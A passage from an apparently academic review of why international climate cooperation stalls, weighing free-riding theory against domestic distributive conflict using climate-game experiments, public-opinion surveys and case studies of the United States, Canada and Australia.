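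The model leaves out much of what makes Hale's story convincing. The second country learns about the value of the two countries' combined cuts, so neither gets a private benefit from its own solar farms, and costs don't fall as countries act. The model also has only two countries, which move in a fixed order, whereas at a COP nearly 200 governments can all wait to see what the others do. Melnick's main contribution is to show that free riding can be hidden. If countries copy one another's policies, that does not prove that nobody is free riding, because learning may be the stronger force.

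### Telling the models apart

The models differ most clearly on what happens when one large country cuts its emissions further:

| Model | Response of other countries |
|---|---|
| Coalition model, each unit equally valuable | Outsiders do not respond |
| Coalition model, each further unit less valuable | Outsiders cut less |
| Catalytic cooperation | Some cut more, if the first country's action lowered their costs |
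| Free riding with learning | They cut less or more, depending on what they learn |

The simplest free-riding model therefore predicts the same calm response to the American withdrawal in 2017 that Hale describes. In that model, countries outside the coalition were already doing only what suited them, and they continue to do so, so the reaffirmed pledges don't help us choose between the two models. Wind and solar power are better evidence, because the coalition model doesn't explain why one country's action would lower another's costs.

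A deeper problem is that nearly all the models treat each country as a single player. Hale comes closest to modeling politics within a country, since he allows for fossil fuel companies that capture governments and new industries that push back. In the coalition model, a coal company's lobbying can appear only as a higher cost of abatement, c. The model would correctly predict that a government will cut emissions little, but it could not show whether the reason is that abatement is truly expensive or that the government fears the coal industry.

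## Laboratory experiments and opinion surveys on conditional cooperation

People often behave differently from the countries in these models. Many are conditional cooperators, who contribute only if enough others do. A group of such people may contribute a great deal or almost nothing, depending on what each expects the others to do. If voters are like this too, inaction in one country could weaken support for climate policy in others. Economists have studied conditional cooperation by having students play climate games for cash, and political scientists have asked voters whether their views depend on what other countries do. The results of the games and the surveys are rather different.

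### Playing for a joint target

The biologist Manfred Milinski and four colleagues published the best-known climate game in 2008. Six students each started with €40. In each of ten rounds, a player could put €0, €2 or €4 into a shared account, with a group target of €120 by the end. If the group reached the target, the players kept whatever they had not contributed. If it fell short, they lost that money with a probability they knew from the start.

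A fair share was €2 a round, or €20 in all, which left a player with €20. The alternative was to contribute nothing and gamble.

| Probability of losing everything | Expected earnings if nobody contributes | Earnings if everyone pays a fair share | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | €4 | €20 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €36 | €20 | 0 of 10 |

Players who cared only about money were right to gamble at 10%, so those failures are not evidence of incapacity. The result at 90% is more worrying, because half the groups failed even though everyone knew the target and the danger, and cooperation paid five times as much as doing nothing.

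Max Planck Society's *People don't put a high value on climate protection* describes a later experiment in which Milinski's team varied when the reward for success arrived. Seven of ten groups reached the €120 target when successful players received their reward the next day, and four of ten did when players had to wait several weeks. In a third version, the reward was newly planted oak trees, which would mainly benefit later generations. None of the eleven groups succeeded, and they collected only €57 on average. This fits Gardiner's argument about generations, although some students may not have cared much for oak trees.

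### Rich and poor players

All of Milinski's players in 2008 started with the same amount of money. In *Inequality, communication, and the avoidance of disastrous climate change*, Tavoni, Dannenberg and colleagues (2011) added a version in which earlier contributions left some players richer than others. They recruited 240 students, kept the groups of six and the €120 target, and set the probability of loss at 50%. A computer made everyone's choices in the first three rounds, contributing €2 a round for each player in the equal version. In the unequal version, it contributed €4 a round for three players and nothing for the other three, which left the "poor" with €28 and the "rich" with €40 at the start of the fourth round. The rich players roughly represent countries that have grown rich while using up the carbon budget.

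If all six then paid €2 a round, a rich player would end with €26 and a poor one with €14. But a poor player would also end with €14 on average if everybody stopped contributing and gambled. So the poor could expect to gain from success only if the rich paid more than an equal share of the remaining cost.

| Groups that reached the target | Equal players | Unequal players |
|---|---|---|
| No communication | 5 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
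| Players could announce non-binding pledges | 7 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

With ten groups in each version, the fall from five successes to two could easily be chance. The benefit of pledges is a little better supported, because it appears in both columns. How the groups played is more informative than how many succeeded. In the unequal groups that succeeded, the rich players made up for their head start, and rich and poor each contributed about €20 over the whole game. In the groups that failed, the rich contributed €12.83 on average and the poor €18.17. The rich players in successful groups already gave more in their first free choice, €3.17 compared with €2.06 in failing groups.

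Afterwards, 90% of the poor players but only 62% of the rich agreed that the rich should have contributed more. This kind of distributive conflict could make a group fail even if every member wanted to reach the target. Such a failure does not require free riders in the usual sense, although a rich player who waits for the poor to pay looks much like one.

Tavoni and colleagues concluded that the poor will not compensate for inaction by the rich. Later versions of the game make this less certain. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* describes an experiment in which players started with €20 to €60 and poorer players gave up a larger share of their money than richer ones. *When Fairness Is Not Enough* also reports disproportionate contributions from the poor. Unlike Tavoni's experiment, these did not begin with three rounds in which the computer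 took the poor players' money, and people may be more willing to make up for others' low contributions when they do not feel they have already paid.

Communication seems to help more generally. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* reports that with communication, players already inclined to contribute kept doing so for longer when the group fell behind, but committed free riders ignored what others told them.

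### Known and unknown thresholds

In these games the players know exactly how much they must contribute to be safe, but climate scientists cannot give governments such a number. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) separated uncertainty about how bad a catastrophe would be from uncertainty about the threshold that triggers it. Cooperation collapsed when players were unsure of the threshold, while uncertainty about the damage made little difference.

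*On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014) reports their next experiment, which shows the reason most clearly. Each of ten players could contribute up to ten cheap chips, which cost €0.10 apiece, and ten expensive chips, which cost €1 apiece. Each contributed chip paid every player €0.05, representing the benefit of slowing gradual warming. If the group contributed fewer chips than a threshold, each player lost €15.

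If the threshold is known to be 150 and each player contributes 15 chips, ten cheap and five expensive, a player who holds back one expensive chip saves €1 and loses €15, so nobody wants to hold back. As Barrett put it in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, "nature herself enforces an agreement to avoid catastrophe". But if the others contribute nothing, one player's 20 chips cannot prevent the disaster, so it is best to contribute nothing as well. Because both outcomes are stable, the game is a stag hunt.

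Now suppose the threshold could lie anywhere in a range R chips wide, with every value equally likely. Within that range, one more chip no longer decides whether disaster strikes. It only lowers the probability by 1/R. To the player who contributes it, the chip is therefore worth

€0.05 + €15/R.

An expensive chip costs €1, so it is worth contributing only if R is no more than 15/0.95, or about 15.8. When the range runs from 140 to 160, R is 20, and the chip is worth €0.80 to its owner but €8 to the group of ten, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma again.

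Barrett and Dannenberg tested this prediction on 500 students, with ten groups for each range. The average threshold was always 150.

| Threshold | Value of an expensive chip to its owner | Result | Players who gave at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 exactly | €15.05 if it is the deciding chip | 8 of 10 groups avoided disaster | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | €1.55 | 4 groups were safe, and 6 had at least a 30% chance | 80% |
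| 140 to 160 | €0.80 | No group avoided disaster | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | €0.55 | No group avoided disaster | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | €0.20 | One group lowered the risk by 7 points | 18% |

When the range widened from ten chips to twenty, the students' behaviour changed because their incentives did, not because they had become less capable of cooperation. Someone who saw only the last three rows might wrongly conclude that these students could not coordinate. The students contributed more than the zero that theory predicts, though mostly cheap chips.

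A separate experiment, *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game*, gave similar results. Every group succeeded when it knew the threshold. Groups did worst when they knew neither the threshold nor the odds of its possible values, which is closer to the position of governments. Still, according to *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, players cooperate more when the threshold is uncertain than when there is none.

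It is harder to say which side of the line the real climate is on. Barrett and Dannenberg cite evidence that the polar ice sheets tipped in the distant past when CO2 was somewhere between 350 and 550 parts per million, a wide range that the current concentration is already well inside. But the width that players can tolerate also depends on the damage and the cost of preventing it. If an expensive chip cost €0.60 instead of €1, the dividing line would move from 15.8 to about 27, and the 140–160 game would become a stag hunt. Cheaper clean technology could therefore help where better climate science cannot, although the experiment did not test this.

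Better science may also come too late. Early warning signals can be false alarms, or can appear only when little time is left to cut emissions. Climate change may have many thresholds, each affecting some countries more than others, as well as steady damage that involves no threshold. Still, the experiments explain how governments could sincerely endorse a limit such as 2°C and then fail to act on it. Setting a limit in a treaty does not create a physical threshold there, and a country that emits a little more does not expect its own emissions to make the difference.

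### A laboratory test of pledge-and-review

The Paris Agreement relies on countries reviewing one another's pledges. Barrett and Dannenberg (2016), in *An Experimental Investigation into ‘Pledge and Review’ in Climate Negotiations*, simulated this process in a small experiment. Groups of five players chose a collective target, announced individual pledges and then contributed chips in two stages. Neither the target nor the pledges were binding. Disaster was certain if a group contributed 50 chips or fewer, and the risk fell steadily to zero if it contributed all 100 of its chips. Full cooperation would have earned each player €24, against €14.50 if nobody contributed, but each player did better individually by keeping the expensive chips.

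In three of the four versions, players also graded one another from 1 ("very good") to 6 ("insufficient"), the scale used in German schools. The grades cost nobody any money. Depending on the version, players gave them after the pledges, between the two contribution stages, or at the end.

Review raised targets and pledges more reliably than contributions. When players knew that grading would come at the end, they proposed targets about 13 chips higher than groups without review. Their contributions were 19% higher, enough to reduce the average probability of disaster from 84% to 62%, but a difference this large would occur about one time in nine even if review had no effect. The other two kinds of review made no clear difference to contributions.

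The statistical analysis suggests how such a gain could come about. In groups whose target was 13 chips higher, individual pledges were about 2.7 chips higher. People who pledged more gave somewhat more, and people who heard higher pledges also gave more because they expected more from others. Together these effects come to nearly two extra chips per player. The grading itself added nothing, so review worked, if it worked at all, by encouraging people to aim higher at the start.

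A few free riders did a lot of harm to their groups. Among the 11 groups that contributed at least 75 chips, only one had a member who gave five chips or fewer in the first stage. The six groups that contributed 50 or fewer had 1.66 such members on average. Other players noticed and gave less in the second stage, as conditional cooperators would. These six groups had pledged 74.5 chips on average, so their pledges had not looked especially low.

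In every version, players' targets exceeded their pledges, and their pledges exceeded their contributions. Governments have behaved the same way since Paris. However, the game had one set of pledges and lasted a single session, so it could not test whether reviews every five years gradually build trust. Governments also answer to newspapers and courts, which might make a bad review hurt more than an anonymous grade. But the students could compare chips directly, while countries state their pledges in different units and dispute what counts as a fair effort.

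Other economists have tested a simplified version of Harstad's bargaining model in the laboratory and found that pledge-and-review made groups better off. The process may have let conditional cooperators test their partners' willingness to cooperate without risking much. The laboratory evidence therefore doesn't show that the Paris design is useless, but it gives little support to the hope that peer review alone will change free riders' behaviour.

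### What citizens say about other countries

Most voters say they would not turn against climate policy if other countries failed to do their share, which differs from how the students behaved. *Conditional Cooperation and Climate Change* (Tingley and Tomz 2013) analyses polls from 26 countries. One, from 2009, asked Americans and Europeans whether they should do as much as they could against climate change even if others did less, or only as much as others did. On average, 79% chose the first, from 61% in Turkey to 92% in Portugal.

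The other poll, by the World Bank, asked people in 16 countries what their government should do if that year's Copenhagen conference produced an agreement, and what it should do if the conference failed.

| Preferred policy | Average | China | United States | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act whatever others decide | 86% | 96% | 73% | 67% |
| Act only if others agree to act | 8% | 2% | 12% | 19% |
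| Act only if others do not | 3% | 2% | 3% | 2% |
| Do nothing in either case | 4% | 0% | 13% | 13% |

The World Bank asked whether a country would have "a responsibility" to act without an agreement, which probably encouraged people to say yes. The transatlantic poll used more neutral wording but still found nearly as many unconditional supporters. Expected costs didn't explain the answers either. In every country, people who thought climate action would raise energy prices were at least as willing to act unconditionally as people who did not.

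Tingley and Tomz asked 708 Americans what the United States should do if most other countries increased, maintained or cut their use of fossil fuels. They scored the answers from −100, for a large American increase, to 100, for a large cut. The average was 53 when other countries stayed as they were, 64 when others made small cuts, and above 70 when others made large ones. The average did not fall when other countries burned more. Some respondents then wanted the United States to do less, but about as many wanted it to do more to make up for the increase.

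So these Americans were conditional in one direction only. About 55% gave the same answer in all five situations, while 23% consistently followed other countries up and down. The 55% includes many people who always chose the largest cut on offer. They could not have followed other countries further up, but they could have followed them down and chose not to. The volunteers came from an online job site and were more left-wing than the country as a whole, although Republicans in the sample showed a similar pattern.

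The same respondents were much more willing to punish a polluter in other ways. When told that a country had broken its word and was burning more fossil fuel, only 3% wanted the United States to burn more in return, while 37% wanted to cut off trade. If the country had broken a treaty rather than an informal promise, 51% wanted to cut off trade. This preference for trade penalties over extra pollution fits the game theory fairly well. The result also suggests that a treaty without penalties of its own may still be useful, because it may make voters more willing to support penalties outside the treaty. However, it is easier to support ending trade in a survey than to pay more for imported goods.

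#### Experiments inside surveys

Other researchers found that people do care whether other countries participate. In 2013 Michael Bechtel and Kenneth Scheve showed people in France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States hypothetical climate agreements whose terms varied at random. Support was higher for agreements that cost less, included more countries, divided the cost by a recognised principle of fairness and imposed a small penalty on countries that missed their targets. Tingley and Tomz reanalysed the data and found that people preferred broad agreements by roughly the same margin however much their own household would pay.

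These results are compatible with unconditional support. Someone can prefer a treaty with 160 members to one with 20, and still prefer the small treaty to none. Asking people to compare treaties shows whether they value participation, but not whether they would stop supporting cuts if other countries stayed out.

Thomas Bernauer and Robert Gampfer addressed that question more directly in 2015, using survey experiments in India and the United States, and found that support for acting alone was fairly robust. In 2019, Liam Beiser-McGrath and Bernauer surveyed about 3,000 people each in China and the United States. Respondents had strong preferences about how much other countries should contribute. But telling some of them that other countries were failing to reduce their emissions did not undermine their support for the design of international climate agreements.

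Governments often pledge one emissions cut unconditionally and a deeper one if others act or provide money. Aklin, Buntaine and Mildenberger (2023), in *Conditionality and the Politics of Climate Change*, tested how the public responds to such pledges in three experiments across ten countries with large emissions. Only unconditional pledges increased support for ambitious policy in other countries. Requests for money or technology gained support abroad only when the requesting country also made an ambitious unconditional pledge. In most countries, people wanted their own government to attach conditions only if the unconditional part of its pledge already matched the average effort needed to prevent dangerous warming.

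This is evidence against tit for tat as a way to win over foreign voters, and it supports Aklin and Mildenberger's wider doubts about the free-riding model. Foreign action may still matter, though. If one country's unconditional pledge raises support in another, some people are responding to what others do, though apparently to a good example rather than a bargain.

### What people believe about one another

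Peter Andre and colleagues published a much larger survey in 2024, covering nearly 130,000 people in 125 countries. They asked whether people would contribute 1% of their household income every month to fight global warming, and 69% said they would. They also asked people to guess what percentage of their fellow citizens would say the same, and the average guess was 43%.

A gap of 26 percentage points could matter for conditional cooperators. Someone who will contribute only if at least half of the country does would stay out if they believed the share was 43%, but join in if they knew it was 69%. If most people think this way, the country could be stuck in the bad outcome of a stag hunt only because its citizens underestimate one another's willingness to contribute. Telling them the true figure would then be a very cheap climate policy.

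A less cheerful explanation for the gap is that people may exaggerate their own generosity to an interviewer and judge others more realistically. If so, 43% might be the better forecast of how many would actually pay. Similarly, the students in Barrett and Dannenberg's pledge-and-review experiment gave themselves better grades than others gave them, and contributed less than they had promised. Andre's survey didn't collect the money, so it can't settle which explanation is right. Neither explanation has much bearing on free riding between countries, because the question was about fellow citizens.

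### Why the games and surveys disagree

Students in the pledge-and-review game gave about three-quarters of a chip more for every extra chip they expected from each of the others, and they cut back when they saw others free riding. Yet most survey respondents say that foreign free riding would not change their views. Part of the reason for this difference is that the games measure behaviour, while the surveys measure only what people say. A student who contributes €15 to a failing group loses that money, whereas a survey respondent can support the largest possible cut without paying anything.

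The two groups were also answering different questions. In a threshold game, a player's contribution is wasted if others contribute too little, so players have a reason to watch what others do. The surveys mentioned no threshold, and a respondent who thinks that every tonne does some damage has a reason to favour cuts whatever other countries do, particularly if the cuts also clean the air at home. The coalition model with equally valuable units makes the same prediction, so the lack of conditional support among voters is not good evidence that there is no free riding.

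The surveys also don't measure how much action people would support. "As much as it can" may mean $5 a month to one person and $500 to another. Someone could support action regardless of what other countries do and still want a smaller emissions cut than the world needs from their country. That person would count as an unconditional supporter in the poll and a low contributor in the game.

The games have their own weaknesses. Tavoni and colleagues recruited students at the University of Magdeburg, as did Barrett and Dannenberg, and the players risked tens of euros in groups of five to ten. Most comparisons rest on about ten groups each. Unlike governments, the students had no oil industry to protect or election to win, and the organisers enforced the rules. Half of Milinski's groups succeeded, but that is no reason to think countries have a 50% chance of success. The relative results, such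 as the collapse of cooperation when the threshold becomes uncertain, probably apply to governments better than the success rates do.

Neither method observes the governments that sign treaties. *Extortionate strategies dominate the climate change game* (Milinski, 2015) came closest, with a game among six "countries" of three players each. When players could choose representatives to contribute on their country's behalf, they tended to elect selfish ones, who gave little and left fairer representatives to make up most of the difference. People who are fairly generous themselves may prefer a hard bargainer to negotiate for them, and a poll of individual citizens would not detect this.

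If the surveys are even roughly right, most governments could do more without waiting for other countries or losing their voters. To explain why governments have not done more, Tingley and Tomz suggested that leaders may be holding out for concessions from other countries, or that interest groups at home may be blocking policies that most people say they want.

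## Case studies of who blocked climate policy

If most voters would accept climate policy whatever other countries do, something else must be holding governments back. In 2020 Aklin and Mildenberger found that the opponents of climate policy were mainly at home. They had compared governments' actions with the view, common among economists, that the obstacle lies abroad. William Nordhaus, for example, who later won a Nobel prize for his work on climate economics, wrote in 2015 that treaties had largely failed because of strong incentives to free ride, as BloombergQuint's *All Politics Is Local, Including Climate Politics* recounts.

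### What each theory predicts

Aklin and Mildenberger distinguish the strongest form of free-riding theory from weaker ones. In the strongest form, governments hold back unless others reciprocate or a treaty restrains free riders. In a weaker form, some governments act anyway, but do less than they would if they could count on others. In the rival theory, distributive conflict, a country's climate policy depends on whether its supporters or its opponents have more domestic power.

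| Event | Strong free-riding theory | Weaker version | Conflict at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treaty is in force | Governments do nothing | They do a little | They act where supporters of climate policy win |
| A large country leaves a treaty | Others retreat | Others hold back somewhat | No general change |
| A new party takes office and nothing changes abroad | Policy stays the same | Policy changes slightly | Policy may change sharply |

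Few economists would defend the strong theory without qualification. The weaker version is harder to test because nobody can observe what a government would have done if other countries had acted differently. For example, a government that taxes carbon at $30 a tonne might have chosen $60 if its trading partners had done the same.

### Policies without a treaty

Finland introduced the first carbon tax in 1990, two years before governments signed the climate convention and seven years before Kyoto. The Netherlands, Norway, Sweden and Denmark followed by 1992. No treaty required these taxes and no large economy had one, so they count heavily against the strong theory, but less against the weaker one. Finland's tax began at little more than €1 a tonne. Sweden's was much higher, but from 1993 Swedish industry paid only a quarter of the household rate. Both theories can explain that discount,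 since steelmakers compete with untaxed foreign firms and are good at lobbying.

Aklin and Mildenberger next cite the American rejection of Kyoto in 2001. If governments cut emissions only when others do, they should have adopted fewer climate policies afterwards, but the pace did not slow. The European Union passed the law creating its carbon market in October 2003, when Kyoto was not yet in force because the United States had rejected it and Russia had not ratified it. The EU therefore limited emissions from its own industry without knowing whether industry elsewhere would face a limit.

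However, the American exit did affect the treaty itself, because Kyoto could then hardly take effect without Japan, Canada and Russia. Those countries knew this, and at talks in Bonn and Marrakesh later in 2001 they obtained generous credits for their forests, which loosened their targets.

The EU has also made some of its plans conditional on what others do. In 1992 the European Commission proposed a tax on energy and carbon that would apply only if Europe's main competitors adopted something similar. They did not, and the tax never passed, although Britain's objection to any European tax would probably have stopped it anyway. Before Copenhagen the EU promised to cut emissions by 20% by 2020, and by 30% if other rich countries made comparable efforts. It never adopted the 30% target. This roughly fits the weaker theory, in which a government makes a first cut regardless and a further cut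 that depends on others.

### The United States from 1993 to 2001

President Clinton proposed a broad energy tax in 1993, and the House of Representatives passed it by 219 votes to 213. Manufacturers and energy companies campaigned against it, Democratic senators from oil-producing states refused to support it, and Clinton settled for a small increase in the petrol tax. The country's only emissions target, which he announced that April, was not binding, and nobody was proposing that the United States take on a burden for China, although opponents did complain that the tax would hurt exporters.

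Four years later the Senate passed the Byrd–Hagel resolution by 95 votes to 0. It opposed any climate treaty that set new limits for industrialised countries without setting them for developing countries in the same period, or that would seriously harm the American economy. On its face, this is the clearest demand for reciprocity in the record, but it also suited the industries that stood to lose from a treaty. Robert Byrd was a Democrat from West Virginia, a coal state, and Chuck Hagel was a Republican from Nebraska. Miners' unions and coal, oil and car companies opposed the treaty, and an industry group spent about $13 million that year on advertisements calling it unfair because it was not global.

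A unanimous vote is hard to interpret, since some of the 95 senators wanted a stronger treaty and others wanted none. Later events offer a rough check on whether the demand for reciprocity was sincere. By early 2010, China and India had made their Copenhagen pledges, and the House had passed a bill to limit American emissions. The Senate's leaders still dropped the bill that July because they could not find 60 votes. China's pledge was voluntary and the economy was weak, so this does not prove that the demand was insincere. But the foreign pledges were not enough to win over the opponents.

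George W. Bush's reversal supports Aklin and Mildenberger's argument better. During the 2000 campaign he promised to limit CO2 from American power stations, which he could have done without a treaty. On 13 March 2001, less than eight weeks after taking office, he withdrew the promise in a letter to four Republican senators. In the same letter he opposed Kyoto because it exempted China and India. Power company lobbyists had pressed the White House in the preceding weeks. A State Department official's notes for a meeting with an industry group that June included the line that Bush had rejected Kyoto partly because of the group's input.

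Little that happened abroad between Bush's promise to limit CO2 and his reversal would explain the change. At home, there was lobbying, but California was also suffering blackouts, and Bush cited a government forecast that limits on CO2 would raise electricity prices. An economist could therefore argue that cutting emissions had become more expensive, so a self-interested country cut less.

### Canada under Harper

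Canada ratified Kyoto in December 2002, almost two years after Bush rejected it, which the strong theory cannot easily explain. The Liberal government then did little to meet the target, and by 2005 Canada's emissions were about a quarter above their 1990 level. Stephen Harper's Conservatives, who had opposed the treaty from the start, took office in 2006. Their most loyal supporters lived in Alberta, where companies extract oil from tar sands.

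Canadian governments tied their targets to American policy, so domestic conflict probably doesn't fully explain this. In *From Gridlock to Ratchet*, Rowan (2025) cites a study of the Kyoto talks, which found that officials told Canada's negotiators to aim for emissions one percentage point above the American level. The final targets were cuts of 6% for Canada and 7% for the United States. In 2010 Harper's government replaced its own target for 2020 with the American one, a cut of 17% from 2005, and said it would adjust the number to match whatever Congress enacted. Canada sells most of its exports to the United States, so its companies had good reason to fear stricter rules than their American rivals faced.

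Yet British Columbia began taxing carbon in 2008 without waiting for any American state, and Justin Trudeau's government introduced a national carbon price in 2019, during President Trump's first term. Trudeau's successor, Mark Carney, ended the charge on consumers in April 2025, after the opposition had spent more than two years blaming it for the cost of living, but he kept the price for industry. Elections and party politics therefore explain the timing of Canadian policy changes fairly well, while the American example seems to have influenced how ambitious the policy was.

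### Australia under Howard and Labor

John Howard's government announced in 2002 that it would not ratify Kyoto, partly because the United States and developing countries had no targets. But Australia's target allowed its emissions to rise by 8%, and the government expected to come close to meeting it anyway. Staying out therefore saved Australia little, which makes free riding a weak motive. Coal companies had a stronger motive because they feared what later targets might require.

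Kevin Rudd's Labor government in Australia ratified the Kyoto Protocol in December 2007, while Bush was still president and China had no target. Rudd then tried to create an emissions market. The Australian Senate rejected it twice in 2009, and the opposition leader who had supported it lost the party leadership by a single vote. Labor put a price on carbon in July 2012, starting at A$23 a tonne, and Tony Abbott's conservative government repealed it two years later.

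Neither Australia's share of the damage from warming nor the behaviour of its main trading partners changed much over those years. A model that treats Australia as one player with fixed payoffs cannot explain why its carbon price was introduced under one governing party and repealed under another.

But Aklin and Mildenberger's three main cases are all large fossil fuel producers whose parties fight openly over energy. Domestic conflict is easiest to see in such countries. It may explain less about why a government with no coal mines and no angry opposition still does little.

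### Why losers organise better than winners

Losses from climate policy tend to fall heavily on a few companies and regions, while its benefits are spread thinly over everyone else. In the earlier example, a law would cost a coal company $3 million a year and bring each of a million households $5. If a $500,000 campaign could raise or lower the law's chance of passing by 20 percentage points, a campaign against it would be worth 0.2 × $3 million, or $600,000, to the company, so the company would pay for one. A campaign in favour would be worth 0.2 × $5 million, or $1 million, to the households together, but only $1 to each. Each household does best to let the others pay, so the campaign in favour may never happen, even though it is worth more.

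This is also a collective-action problem, as the economist Mancur Olson pointed out in the 1960s, but it arises among a country's own citizens. Free riding therefore plays a part even in the theory that is supposed to replace it as an explanation. An environmental group or a political party may reduce free riding among citizens, but a treaty between governments does not.

Workers in polluting industries can oppose climate policy as strongly as owners do. Coal miners' unions support left-wing parties and mining companies fund right-wing ones, so the industry often has allies in government whichever party wins. Mildenberger calls this double representation. It would explain why a Democrat led the Senate's resistance to Kyoto and why Labor struggled to pass its own climate policy in Australia.

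### Conflict between owners of assets

In *Asset Revaluation and the Existential Politics of Climate Change*, Colgan, Green and Hale (2021) propose a theory of how conflict over climate policy develops. In their theory, owners of assets that add to warming oppose owners of assets that warming threatens, such as fisheries, coastal houses, and farms in dry regions. People who own both kinds take a side based on the balance between them and how easily they can sell or convert their assets.

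Asset values also change over time, as each new climate policy lowers the value of a coal plant and each flood lowers the value of a house on the coast. Colgan and colleagues call politics existential when owners could lose everything, because even a compromise that delays a mine's closure eventually closes it. They expect such conflicts to spread and to strain trade agreements, since countries will adopt climate policies at different speeds.

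Matthew Paterson, a political scientist, doubts that owners of threatened assets will ever matter much. In a critique for E-International Relations, he points out that the low-lying Netherlands has not led the world on climate, and that the Maldives campaigned at the UN while its emissions per person rose from 0.77 to 3.04 tonnes between 1990 and 2016. The delay between emission and harm weakens these owners further, because by the time a Florida homeowner feels the loss, it is decades too late for the policy that would have saved the house. Paterson thinks the real rivals of the fossil fuel industry are owners of new clean assets, such as wind farms, who have profits to defend now.

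Recent American policy is a discouraging test of that idea. Congress passed large tax credits for clean energy in 2022, and most of the resulting factories went to Republican-held districts. In March 2025, 21 House Republicans asked their leaders to protect the credits. That July, nearly all of them voted for a law that ended most of the wind and solar credits early. Three years may be too little time for a new industry to gain political influence. In *Existential Politics*, Green wants governments to speed this up by using tax, finance and trade rules to create more owners of clean assets and constrain owners of fossil ones.

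Some countries might gain from warming. Gazmararian and Milner (2022), in *Political Cleavages and Changing Exposure to Global Warming*, used an economic model that projects net losses for Brazil, Nigeria, India and Spain, possible net gains for Canada, Russia and Norway, and a borderline result for the United States and China. A government that expects to gain is not free riding when it pollutes, because it does not want warming to be limited. Gazmararian and Milner found that countries facing losses were more likely to cut emissions after climate disasters, while the size of a country's fossil fuel reserves was an inconsistent predictor of its behaviour.

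The paper's projections depend on a single model that works mainly through temperature, and Norway is an awkward case because it has taxed carbon since 1991. Still, the paper identifies an assumption that both sides of the debate had made without much argument.

### The reply from Kennard and Schnakenberg

Kennard and Schnakenberg objected in 2023 that Aklin and Mildenberger had tested the wrong predictions. They argued that standard models of collective action do not imply that countries will match one another's policies or do nothing without a treaty. If they are right, Finland's tax and the steady pace of policy after 2001 are not evidence against those models.

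Aklin and Mildenberger found that countries made some cuts without a treaty and ignored one another's departures. The simplest version of the coalition model predicts the same behavior, so the objection has force.

Aklin and Mildenberger replied briefly that empirical evidence for free riding was still missing. The disagreement is partly about which side has the burden of proof. Kennard and Schnakenberg are right that the tests do not refute the model. But the model survives them only because it is compatible with most of what governments do, and that does not justify treating it as the standard explanation of the stall.

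#### One refusal, two explanations

Aklin and Mildenberger had already conceded part of this in 2020, when they described free riding and domestic conflict as observationally equivalent, meaning that both theories predict the same behaviour. Suppose a government refuses to close a coal plant, although closing it would bring the country $20 million in benefits. The refusal looks the same from abroad whether closure would cost the country $50 million or $10 million. If it would cost $50 million, the government may be free riding on cuts made elsewhere. If it would cost $10 million, free riding can't explain the refusal, and the plant's owners have probably won a fight at home.

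Action by some countries also does not rule out free riding, since a country can make the cuts that pay for themselves and leave the rest to others. Melnick makes a related distinction between doing less than the world needs and doing less *because* others do more. Detecting the first requires an estimate of the ideal amount of action, while the second would appear as a negative relationship between countries' policies.

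The theories imply different carbon prices. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated in 2023 that a tonne of CO2 does about $190 of damage worldwide. The EU produces roughly a sixth of the world's economic output. If it also suffers a sixth of the damage, a purely self-interested EU would charge about $32 a tonne. Permits in its carbon market averaged more than €60 in every year from 2022 to 2025. Many other governments subsidise fuel, although a free rider gains nothing by pushing the carbon price below zero. The International Monetary Fund estimated that governments spent about $1.3 trillion in 2022 on keeping fuel below its cost of supply.

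Both comparisons are imprecise because estimates of damage vary enormously, the EU's carbon market covers less than half of its emissions, and cleaner air would justify part of the carbon price. But governments that follow only national self-interest should not be this far apart, and domestic politics is the obvious explanation.

### Do countries respond to one another?

Rowan tested whether countries respond to others' pledges, using the targets that 112 countries submitted before the Paris conference of 2015 and updated before the Glasgow conference of 2021. If countries free ride, their new targets should be weaker when their trading partners' earlier targets were strong, but if only domestic conflict matters, the two should be unrelated.

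Rowan found that 73 countries had strengthened their targets, 30 had weakened them and nine had left them unchanged. Countries strengthened their targets more when their peers had started with strong ones. Countries seemed to influence each other through shared membership of international organisations rather than through trade, whose separate effect disappeared once Rowan accounted for those memberships.

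This is evidence against both simple theories, but it is not overwhelming. Countries that belong to the same organisations also tend to have similar wealth and politics, so they may have raised their targets for similar domestic reasons. When Rowan compared countries only with others in the same region, the result was no longer statistically significant. The targets are also promises, which are easier to make than emissions cuts.

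Melnick tested whether countries free ride by looking at the climate laws they passed after American presidential elections. Countries that free ride should pass more climate laws after Trump wins, to make up for American inaction, and fewer after Biden wins. In his data, the chance that a country passed a climate law in a given month was about 7 percentage points higher after Biden won in 2020, compared with an average of under 12%. After Trump won in 2016, it was about 2 points lower, a difference that could easily be random.

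The estimates have the opposite signs from those free riding predicts, but the method is poorly suited to the question. Parliaments take months or years to pass a law, so a jump at an election date mostly involves bills that governments had already drafted. The 2020 estimate also uses about four years of data on either side, a period that includes the pandemic and the deadline for new Paris pledges.

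*Does the World Free Ride on US Pledges*, by Houser, Larsen and Greenstone, gives a more favorable estimate of American influence. It calculates that the rest of the world promised to cut 3.9 tonnes for every tonne that the United States promised to cut by 2030 in its first Paris pledge. For 2050 the ratio is between 7 and 10.8. These ratios compare promises with a forecast made before Paris, and they do not measure what other countries would have promised without the United States. If every country promised the same percentage cut and the United States emitted an eighth of the total, the ratio would be 7 to 1 even if no country had responded to another's pledge. A ratio of 3.9 means that the United States had promised more than its proportional share.

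### The American departure of 2025–26

Trump's 2017 decision to leave the Paris Agreement appears to have had largely domestic causes. Twenty-two Republican senators urged him to leave, though even ExxonMobil and at least one large coal company asked him to stay. The agreement did not oblige the United States to make any particular emissions cut, although Trump complained that it let China and India keep building coal plants. A government that only wanted to free ride could therefore have stayed in, pledged little and done less. Leaving spared the United States almost no emissions cuts, but it pleased Trump's supporters.

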